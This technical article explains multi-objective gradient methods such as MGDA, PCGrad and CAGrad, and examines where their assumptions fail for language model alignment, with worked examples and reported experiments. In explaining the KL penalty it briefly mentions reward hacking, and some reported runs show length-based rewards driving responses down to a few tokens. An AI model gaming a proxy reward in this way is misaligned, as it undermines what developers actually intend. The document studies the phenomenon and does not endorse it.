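# Assumptions of classical multi-objective optimisation that break for language model alignment

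## What does multi-objective optimisation assume, and how is a language model aligned?

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices where several quantities matter and no option is best on all of them. An engineer designing a wing wants low drag and low weight, but past some point reducing one increases the other. The field began in operations research and has since split into many branches. One uses gradients, which measure how each quantity responds to a small change in the design. Machine-learning researchers adopted that branch because they already use gradients to train neural networks.

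Alignment is the stage of training that makes a language model, which has already learned to predict text, behave as its developers intend. Developers want the model's answers to be helpful and true, and not to assist with a crime. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists alignment among the field's applications, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives. But the classical methods were developed for problems where people could write down the objectives, compute them exactly and keep them fixed throughout the run, and it is far from clear that alignment is such a problem.

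### Comparing solutions that have several losses

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $f_1(\theta), \dots, f_m(\theta)$ for its losses, one per objective, where lower is better. (Alignment more often deals in rewards, where higher is better. A reward with its sign flipped is a loss, so nothing hangs on the difference.)

One solution dominates another if it is no worse on any loss and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it, so any solution that is better on one loss is worse on another. The losses of all the Pareto optimal solutions, plotted against each other, form the Pareto front.

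Suppose a developer has four candidate models with two losses each: A at (0, 1), B at (0.6, 0.6), C at (1, 0) and D at (0.7, 0.8). B dominates D, so the developer can discard D. None of the remaining three dominates another. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how much each objective matters, which the definitions do not provide.

The usual way to supply it is scalarisation, which turns the losses into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

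$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^m w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

This is simple, and ordinary training software handles it without change. But no choice of weights selects model B, even though B is Pareto optimal and the obvious compromise. If the first loss has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, model A scores $1-w$, model C scores $w$, and model B scores 0.6 whatever the weights are. The smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is never above 0.5, so A or C always scores lower than B.

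All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line in the plane of the two losses. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last attainable point. Changing the weights tilts the line, so a developer can reach any point on a front that bulges towards the origin. If the front bulges away from the origin, the line touches only the front's endpoints. B lies farther from the origin than the straight line between A and C, so no choice of weights selects it. Chen and colleagues state the general result that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a front, and on a concave front only its endpoints.

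Other scalarisations do reach B. The Tchebycheff method minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum, measuring each loss from the best value that objective can attain alone. With equal weights, the largest weighted loss is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the method selects B. However, taking the maximum creates kinks in the function being minimised, and gradient methods slow down there.

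Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, note that when every loss is a convex function of the parameters, varying the weights in a weighted sum of the losses recovers the entire front. They add that, even in the convex case, weights are hard to choose in advance when the losses have different magnitudes, and evenly spaced weights often give solutions that bunch together on the front. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the guarantee of recovering the entire front does not apply to them. A given network's front may therefore have parts that no choice of weights can reach, though it need not.

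### MGDA, or the shortest vector

Gradient methods ask a more local question. From the current parameters, is there a small step that improves every objective?

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of loss $i$, the per-objective gradient. A small step $d$ changes loss $i$ by roughly the inner product $\langle g_i, d\rangle$, so a step that helps everywhere needs all of these inner products to be negative. A point with no such step is Pareto stationary. An equivalent condition is that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

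$$\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i g_i = 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

One direction of the equivalence is immediate. If the weighted average is zero, then $\sum_i \lambda_i \langle g_i, d\rangle = 0$ for every step $d$, so the inner products $\langle g_i, d\rangle$ cannot all be negative.

Every Pareto optimal point of a smooth, unconstrained problem is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point is not always Pareto optimal. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives a two-parameter example. The first loss has its minimum at (0, 1), and the second is at its minimum everywhere on the unit circle, which includes (0, 1), so that point is best for both. Yet every point on the circle is Pareto stationary, because the second gradient is zero there and a weighted average of the gradients can put all its weight on it. The standard method for finding Pareto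 stationary points stalled near the circle and never reached the shared optimum, while minimising an equal-weight sum of the losses reached it in 1,201 steps. Stationarity does imply optimality if all the losses are convex and the gradients average to zero with all-positive weights, but this guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

The method that stalled is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Its direction goes back to *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* by Fliege and Svaiter (2000), who wanted a version of steepest descent that needs neither weights nor a ranking of the objectives. Désidéri, working on engineering design, named the method and gave a constructive way to find a descent direction common to all the objectives in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012). A 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent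 Algorithm (MGDA)*, presents the method as a cooperative phase between design disciplines, in which all criteria improve until the design reaches the Pareto set and the disciplines have to bargain.

The derivation is short. Jiang (2026), in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization*, sets out Fliege and Svaiter's problem, which is to find the step whose worst effect on any objective is as good as possible:

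$$\min_d \; \max_i \; \langle g_i, d\rangle + \tfrac12 \|d\|^2.$$

The squared length keeps the answer finite, because without it any useful step could grow for ever. Now replace the maximum by a number $t$ that has to be at least as large as every inner product:

$$\min_{t,\,d} \; t + \tfrac12\|d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle g_i, d\rangle \le t \;\text{ for all } i.$$

Attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint. The Lagrangian is

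$$t + \tfrac12\|d\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\langle g_i, d\rangle - t\big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $\sum_i \lambda_i = 1$, so the multipliers are weights. Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $d = -\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, so the best step runs against a weighted average of the gradients. Substituting both back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

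$$\min_{\lambda} \; \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i g_i \Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The set of all weighted averages of the gradients is their convex hull, and MGDA steps in the direction opposite to the shortest vector in it. If that vector is zero, the point is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, the step lowers every loss at first order, because each gradient's inner product with the vector is at least the vector's squared length. The two are equal for every objective with a non-zero weight.

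Take two losses with gradients $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −2. A negative value is what the literature calls gradient conflict: a step that follows one gradient alone harms the other loss at first order. For two gradients the best weight has a closed form, which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, state with a clip to keep it between 0 and 1:

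$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\langle g_2 - g_1,\; g_2\rangle}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{3 + 1}{9 + 1} = 0.4, \qquad \lambda_2 = 0.6.$$

The combined vector is $0.4\,(2,0) + 0.6\,(-1,1) = (0.2, 0.6)$. Its inner product is 0.4 with $g_1$ and $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$ with $g_2$. Moving against the combined vector with a step size of 0.1 lowers each loss by about 0.04.

The plain average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5). Its inner product is 1 with $g_1$ but 0 with $g_2$, because the longer gradient dominates the average. The same step of 0.1 lowers the first loss by about 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged at first order, so whether the second loss rises depends on its curvature.

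Two later methods aim at the same problem. PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), checks each pair of gradients for conflict and, where it finds one, removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other before it combines them. CAGrad, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, searches a ball around the average gradient $g_0$, of radius $c\,\|g_0\|$, for the vector with the best worst-case improvement. On the example they give:

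| Method | Combined vector | Inner product with $g_1$ | Inner product with $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The vectors differ in length, so the table does not rank the methods. Per unit of length, MGDA improves the weaker objective the most (0.63, against 0.45 for PCGrad), as expected from its derivation. CAGrad points the same way as MGDA here, but in general it moves from the plain average at $c = 0$ towards MGDA as $c$ grows.

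The methods also differ in where they converge. Liu and colleagues point out that MGDA and PCGrad can stop anywhere on the Pareto set, depending on where training started, which leaves no control over the final balance between objectives. CAGrad with $c$ below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss, provided that the gradients do not change too abruptly and the average loss has a lower bound. It therefore still optimises a weighted sum, and the conflict between gradients affects only the path it takes.

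### Multi-task learning

These gradient-combining methods came into deep learning through multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together. A network for street scenes may have shared layers that turn an image into features, followed by one task head for labelling each pixel, one for separating individual objects and one for estimating depth. Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on this problem, on recognising overlapping handwritten digits and on predicting 40 facial attributes. The common practice was to minimise a weighted sum of the task losses, but they objected that finding good weights requires a computationally intensive grid search or a rule of thumb.

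Their algorithm updates each task head with an ordinary gradient step on that task's loss, since no other loss depends on it. For the shared layers, it computes one gradient per task, finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, and steps in the opposite direction. With more than two tasks there is no closed form, so the solver starts from equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards one task at a time, using the two-gradient formula to decide how far. This problem is small even for a large network, because the solver needs only the inner products between gradients. Computing the gradients takes more work, with one backward pass per task, but a shortcut through the shared representation avoids most of it when each task has its own head.

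Sener and Koltun reported that their method produced better models than competing multi-task methods or training on each task separately. The setting suited the theory well because each task had labelled data and a loss that a few lines of code can compute, and the list of tasks stayed the same throughout training.

### How developers align a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The policy generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Alignment adjusts $\theta$ to make good responses more likely, which is difficult because nobody has a formula for how good a response is.

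Developers therefore collect comparisons. Annotators, who may be people or other models, see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Write $y_w$ for the response that they preferred and $y_l$ for the other. A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to give any response a score $r(x, y)$. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to choices by

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

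and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Only differences count, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit reflects how consistently annotators choose, which is not the same as how much the difference matters to a user. Anyone who adds the scores of a helpfulness model and a safety model should keep that in mind.

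Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, give the usual goal:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The expectation is over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. It does this by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty on it is about 0.23 points. Developers include the term because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.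 A policy that moves far from such text can find bad responses that score well, which is called reward hacking.

The expected reward has no gradient that ordinary backpropagation can compute, because sampling a token is a discrete event. A standard identity gets round this:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses, so training can sample some, score them, and make each one more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The resulting policy gradient is a noisy estimate, so practical algorithms add ways to reduce the noise.

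PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses two of them. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that a half-written response will earn, and it updates the policy using the advantage, which is the actual result minus that prediction. It also clips the update, which removes any benefit from moving a token's probability outside a band around its old value, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 times that value.

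GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping but drops the value model. This saves considerable memory and computation, because a value model is often about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and, in the original form, dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer instead of a reward model.

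DPO (direct preference optimisation) dispenses with reinforcement learning altogether. It starts from a known fact about the KL-regularised goal above: the best possible policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards appears, so the unknown term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

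$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bracket is then about 0.69, its sigmoid $\sigma$ is two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. The average runs over a fixed set of pairs, so training doesn't require sampling responses, and the gradient is computed as in ordinary supervised learning.

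Reinforcement learning and DPO both extend straightforwardly to several objectives. For reinforcement learning, most researchers train one reward model per objective and maximise a weighted sum of the scores, with a new training run for each set of weights. Safe RLHF, which Li and colleagues describe as an alternative, maximises a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on a separate cost for unsafe responses. For DPO, Vári-Kakas and colleagues keep one set of preference pairs per objective, which gives one loss per objective. In each case, the objectives all depend on the same model parameters, so MGDA or a related method can in principle replace the weighted sum. Li and colleagues did this with PPO, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues did it with DPO.

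### The assumptions

The conditions that the classical theorems state are brief. Fliege and Svaiter ask, for problems without constraints, that each loss be continuously differentiable. Jiang's convergence proof also needs gradients that change at a limited rate (Lipschitz continuity) and a bounded set of points at least as good as an early iterate. The conclusion is modest too, since what these methods reach is a Pareto stationary point. Success in practice has rested on more than that, and five assumptions bear on language models:

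1. The developers know the objectives. This is formal in the plainest sense, because each theorem begins with a given list $f_1, \dots, f_m$. Nothing in the mathematics detects an objective that is missing from it.
2. The objectives stay fixed. This is formal as well, though it seldom appears among the stated conditions. Jiang's proof adds up the decrease in each loss over all the steps. The values in between cancel, the total cannot exceed the drop from the early iterate to the minimum, and so the steps must shrink towards zero. If somebody replaces a loss halfway through, the values no longer cancel and the argument stops there.
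3. Training measures the objectives accurately. Half of this is formal: the deterministic theorems use the exact gradient of each $f_i$. The other half is a habit of application, namely the belief that $f_i$ is what the developers want. No theorem mentions it, and a method can converge perfectly on the wrong quantity.
4. Gradients are cheap. The theorems need them to exist and are indifferent to their price. The habit comes from fields where, as Zerbinati, Désidéri and Duvigneau (2011), in *Comparison between MGDA and PAES for Multi-Objective Optimization*, observed, simulation codes already included a carefully validated gradient calculation.
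5. Each objective has outputs of its own. This is purely a habit, and it comes from multi-task learning, where Sener and Koltun's notation gives every task a separate output space and a separate head. The proofs of Fliege and Svaiter or Désidéri need nothing of the kind.

Other branches of the field relax some of these assumptions. Liu and Vicente work with gradients estimated from samples, and *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* covers gradients approximated by a fitted surrogate. Evolutionary algorithms use no gradients, but Chen and colleagues judge them too slow for networks with millions of parameters.

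## What changes when all objectives score the same text?

The easiest of the five assumptions to check is that each objective has its own outputs. Multi-task networks are designed this way, but a language model writes one response to a prompt, and every reward scores that response. The difference matters most when objectives conflict, because a larger network can often satisfy all of them with separate outputs but may not be able to with a single output.

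### A head for each task

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) describes a typical vision network, with a shared encoder, one head for labelling pixels and one for estimating depth. During training each head receives the full gradient of its own loss, and the two gradients mix only in the encoder:

$$g^{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\, g^{\text{depth}} + \lambda\, g^{\text{seg}}.$$

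A shared trunk with independent heads is still the default design. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), which compares 64 image encoders on tree segmentation and stereo depth, calls it the reference formulation. When the researchers test segmentation, they discard the depth head.

Sener and Koltun's definition of a Pareto stationary point also separates the task heads from the shared layers. Each task's loss must have zero gradient in that task's head, whereas in the shared layers only a weighted average of the tasks' gradients must be zero. Any compromise between tasks therefore takes place in the shared layers.

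Separate heads can resolve a conflict even between tasks that need opposite outputs. Suppose one task is to return the input $x$ and the other is to return $-x$. Let the shared layer compute $h = wx$ and let the heads multiply $h$ by $a_1$ and $a_2$. Take $x = 1$, squared errors, $w = 0.5$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Both outputs are 0.5, while the targets are 1 and −1. The gradients with respect to $w$ are −1 and 3, so the tasks conflict in the shared layer. But training the second head on its own loss lowers $a_2$. If $a_2$ reaches −1 while $a_1$ and $w$ are unchanged, both gradients are −1, and both losses fall to zero as $w$ grows to 1. A network with one output $u$ for both tasks would have losses $(u-1)^2$ and $(u+1)^2$, which cannot both be zero.

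*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for linear networks with a shared layer of width $q$ and $k$ regression tasks. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its own lowest training loss at the same time. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, which a weighted sum finds with any weights. They add that the same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the shared layer, and in general a weighted sum cannot reach the whole front.

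*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the transition in a small experiment. Each pair of binary tasks shared one hidden layer but had separate heads, and was trained with 100 random seeds at each width. On the hardest pair, average training accuracy on the two tasks was 62% and 64% with one hidden unit, 76% on both with two, and 88% and 86% with three. From seven units upwards, it was 100% on both. Training accuracy is the relevant measure because the question here is whether the network can fit both tasks, not how well it generalises.

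Engineers can also add capacity only in the layers where tasks conflict. *Recon* (2023) finds the shared layers with the most severe gradient conflicts and gives each task its own copy of them, which greatly reduces severe conflicts for a moderate increase in parameters. A developer could likewise give each objective its own copy of a language model's last layers, but the result would be several policies, and one of them would still have to generate the answer.

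### One response, several rewards

For a language model, write each objective as an expected reward, $J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)]$. Fix a prompt, so that the expectation is a sum over possible responses. The parameters affect only the probabilities in that sum, and $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J_i = \sum_y r_i(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

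The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. It does not depend on the reward, so it is the same for every objective. Objectives differ only in the number that multiplies it.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, derive the same structure for a variant of PPO, where each objective's gradient is its own advantage times a common factor. For a single response, all the per-objective gradients therefore lie on one line, and two of them conflict exactly when their advantages have opposite signs. A batch contains many responses and so many directions, and the gradients need not be parallel. If $a_i(k)$ is the advantage of response $k$ on objective $i$, and $\phi_k$ is that response's log-probability gradient, then over $K$ responses

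$$\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k,l} a_i(k)\, a_j(l)\, \langle \phi_k, \phi_l\rangle.$$

The cosine between two objectives' gradients equals the correlation between their rewards in the batch if the log-probability gradients $\phi_k$ are perpendicular and equally long, and the advantages are rewards minus their batch mean. In practice, the $\phi_k$ overlap because responses share words and depend on the same network weights, but the sampled rewards still contain much of the information about conflict between the objectives.

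A second consequence concerns weighting. With fixed weights $w_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Suppose a response earns 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, each weighted 0.5. The gradient of its log-probability is multiplied by 0.5 whether the developer adds the weighted rewards and computes one gradient, or computes a gradient for each reward and adds the weighted gradients. The two methods give the same result on every sampled batch, not just on average, and they still do if the mean reward is subtracted.

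Scoring the same text with every objective limits what gradient-combining methods can contribute. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all build their updates from non-negative multiples of the per-objective gradients, so some weighted sum of the rewards would have produced the same update, apart from the step length. These methods recompute the weights at every step, and any advantage has to come from how they do so.

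The equality holds only if the rewards are not rescaled and the gradient is not clipped. Some variants of GRPO divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which changes the effective weights from prompt to prompt. To see the effect of clipping, suppose a token's probability has risen to 1.3 times its old value, the upper limit is 1.2, and the token has advantages of +1 and −0.5 on two objectives weighted 0.5 each. If the developer adds the advantages first, the total is +0.25, and clipping removes the token from the update. If the developer clips each objective separately, the first objective contributes nothing, but the second still lowers the token's probability. On the first update after sampling, every token's probability still equals its old value, so this difference appears only when training reuses a batch.

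### Comply or refuse

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked front door without the key, and the policy has two possible responses: comply or refuse. The helpfulness reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, and the safety reward is the reverse. If $p$ is the probability of complying,

$$J_{\text{help}} = p, \qquad J_{\text{safe}} = 1 - p, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_{\text{safe}} = -\nabla_\theta J_{\text{help}}.$$

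The gradients are exact opposites at every parameter value, for any network. A larger model changes how $p$ depends on $\theta$, but the two probabilities still add up to one. In the earlier example with targets $x$ and $-x$, a second head removed the contradiction, but here both objectives score the same text, so there is no second output to adjust.

Every value of $p$ is Pareto optimal, and the classical methods do little to help choose among them. MGDA gives each gradient a weight of one half, gets the zero vector, and stays at whatever $p$ it started from. Maximising a weighted sum pushes $p$ to 1 if helpfulness has the larger weight and to 0 if safety does. To keep $p$ between 0 and 1, the developer needs something that adds curvature to the objective, such as the KL penalty.

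More capacity can still help when the conflict is between prompts, but not when the objectives disagree about the same prompt. Suppose the helpfulness reward is higher for complying on prompt A and equal for both responses on prompt B, while the safety reward is higher for refusing on B and equal for both responses on A. A model that cannot tell the prompts apart has to use one $p$ for both and faces the same conflict as before. A model that can tell them apart complies on A, refuses on B and gets the maximum reward on both objectives.

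Even that disagreement depends on the available responses. Add a third response, which tells the user how to find a locksmith tonight, and suppose that it earns 1 on both rewards. If the policy has one adjustable logit (the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability) for each response, the derivative of $J_i$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r_i(y) - J_i)$. When the policy gives all three responses equal probability, the helpfulness gradient is (1/9, −2/9, 1/9) and the safety gradient is (−2/9, 1/9, 1/9). Both raise the third logit, but they still disagree about the first two. Other probabilities give other answers:

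| P(comply) | P(refuse) | P(locksmith) | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.998 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.32 |

The rewards are the same in every row. When the first two responses are equally likely, the conflict disappears once the third has a probability above about 0.58.

Training also relies on samples, which often miss rare responses. If the locksmith response has a probability of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight responses will not contain it. In those groups the two rewards add up to 1 for every response, so after subtracting the group mean the sampled gradients are opposites, and equal weights produce no update. The developer might conclude that helpfulness and safety are incompatible on this prompt, when the sampled responses just didn't include one that is both helpful and safe. Adjusting the weights doesn't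 fix this, but more varied sampling might, as might showing the model responses like the locksmith one before reinforcement learning starts.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when training on a combined score helps a particular objective. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score, for instance a weighted sum of the rewards. Their idealised update starts from the current policy $\pi$ and chooses the distribution $q$ that maximises

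$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, \pi\big],$$

where a small $\eta$ means a small step. This is the KL-regularised goal of alignment with the current policy as the reference, and the solution has the same exponential form, with $Z$ making the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

For small $\eta$, the exponential is about $1 + \eta s$ and $Z$ is about $1 + \eta \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score under the current policy. Dividing gives

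$$\pi^+(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \bar s(x))\big).$$

Responses with above-average scores become more likely in proportion to their lead. Multiply both sides by the reward $r_i$, sum over responses, and subtract the old average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r_i, s) + O(\eta^2).$$

To first order, an objective rises if the covariance between its reward and the combined score, averaged over prompts, is positive, and falls if it is negative.

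To see the law at work, take a policy that has two modes, or typical kinds of response. If the policy uses mode A with probability $p$ and mode B otherwise, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, s) = p(1-p)\,(r_i^A - r_i^B)\,(s^A - s^B).$$

Suppose A is a long worked solution that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for conciseness, and B is a short answer that scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, A's combined score is 0.55 and B's is 0.70. If the model produces A with probability $p = 0.5$, the covariance with the combined score is $0.25 \times 0.4 \times (-0.15) = -0.015$ for accuracy and $0.25 \times (-0.7) \times (-0.15) = 0.026$ for conciseness. The law therefore predicts that accuracy will fall and conciseness will rise. An exact update with $\eta = 1$ lowers $p$ to 0.463, which reduces average accuracy from 0.700 to 0.685 and raises average conciseness from 0.550 to 0.576.

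If accuracy has a weight above 0.636, A has the higher score and the two changes swap signs. No weights raise both rewards, because neither mode is better on both. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the covariance small whenever $p$ is near 0 or 1, so a covariance near zero can mean that most of the loss has already happened. If training continues with equal weights until $p$ is 0.05, the covariance of accuracy is only about −0.003, although by then accuracy has lost most of what it could lose.

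For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, s) = w_i\, \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j).$$

Variation in an objective's own reward helps that objective improve, while negative covariance with the other rewards holds it back. In every row of the locksmith table, helpfulness and safety covary negatively, but each reward's variance is larger than the magnitude of that covariance, so training on their equally weighted average raises both objectives. Each reward's covariance with the average is 0.005 in the top row, where the third response is rare, and 0.04 in the bottom row. If the policy never produced the third response, this covariance would be zero, and the update could not introduce the response, because multiplying a probability of zero by an exponential gives zero.

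The weighted average of all the covariances is the variance of the combined score, which cannot be negative. So whenever the law predicts that one objective with a positive weight will decline, it also predicts that another will rise.

The covariance of the rewards and the inner product of their gradients are related tests, but they can disagree. In the bottom row of the locksmith table, the gradients have a positive cosine, so a small ordinary gradient step on helpfulness alone also raises safety. The rewards have a covariance of −0.01, so the idealised update on helpfulness alone lowers safety. The ordinary step changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability, which favours the locksmith response because it is already common. The idealised update raises the probabilities of the two helpful responses by the same factor. Lu and Jiang prove that the law also holds for natural-gradient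 steps, which correct for the weighting by probability, when each response has its own logit. They extend it to clipped training if clipping removes little of the update. Actual training takes ordinary gradient steps through weights that all prompts share, so the law only approximates it.

### Testing the law on real models

Lu and Jiang tested the law by computing the covariance for each training prompt and comparing it with the change in score on held-out prompts. One test used IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on three equally weighted rewards. The constraint-following reward is the fraction of instructions that the response satisfies. The helpfulness reward is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. The conciseness reward is 1 if the response is shorter than the average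 response so far in training. The helpfulness reward therefore measures length as a proxy for quality, and it conflicts with the conciseness reward by definition.

Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of training prompts, by far the highest share of the three objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while constraint following gained 0.19. Conciseness also fell, but it started at its maximum and could not rise. The shares of prompts with negative covariance were nearly the same when the researchers changed the weights during training, including with their own controller, COVER.

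This result is weaker support than it first appears. The law averages the covariance over prompts, and that average was slightly positive (about 0.0003), so the law, taken literally, predicted a very small rise. Lu and Jiang instead treat the share of prompts with a negative covariance as a warning sign, which is reasonable but is not what they derived. The decline was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

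The mismatch was clearer in the second test, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although almost no prompt had a negative covariance. When trained on accuracy alone, the same model finished at 0.535, only 0.06 below its peak, so most of the drop came from the other two objectives rather than from unstable training. The drop probably happened because responses became too short. They were about 505 tokens long at the end of accuracy-only training, but 113 with all three rewards. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token responses and an accuracy of zero.

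The other datasets add errors in both directions:

| Dataset and objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness | 42% | −0.04 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | about 0% | +0.34, after falling 0.14 from its peak |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 0% | +0.77 |
| MBPP (short programs), pass rate | 0% | −0.14 |
| XSum (news summaries), coverage | 2% | −0.19 |
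| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety), helpfulness | 29% | +0.33 |

The last four rows come from single runs. The programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens and the summaries from 44 to about 4, and in both cases the objective that declined had a positive average covariance. On the safety data, helpfulness rose considerably even though more than a quarter of prompts had a negative covariance. The law fits the size of changes in GSM8K better. Accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps, while its covariance averaged 0.057, and then levelled off as the covariance fell to 0.009.

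Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law covering only a single update, but that explanation seems incomplete. If every update had raised accuracy on every prompt, accuracy would have risen over the whole run, so something that the first-order formula omits must have contributed. Possible causes include second-order effects, sampling error in the covariances, and the law's treatment of each prompt's responses as separately adjustable, when a network that learns to write less on one prompt will tend to write less on others. The conciseness reward adds to the difficulty because its threshold is a running average, which falls as responses get shorter.

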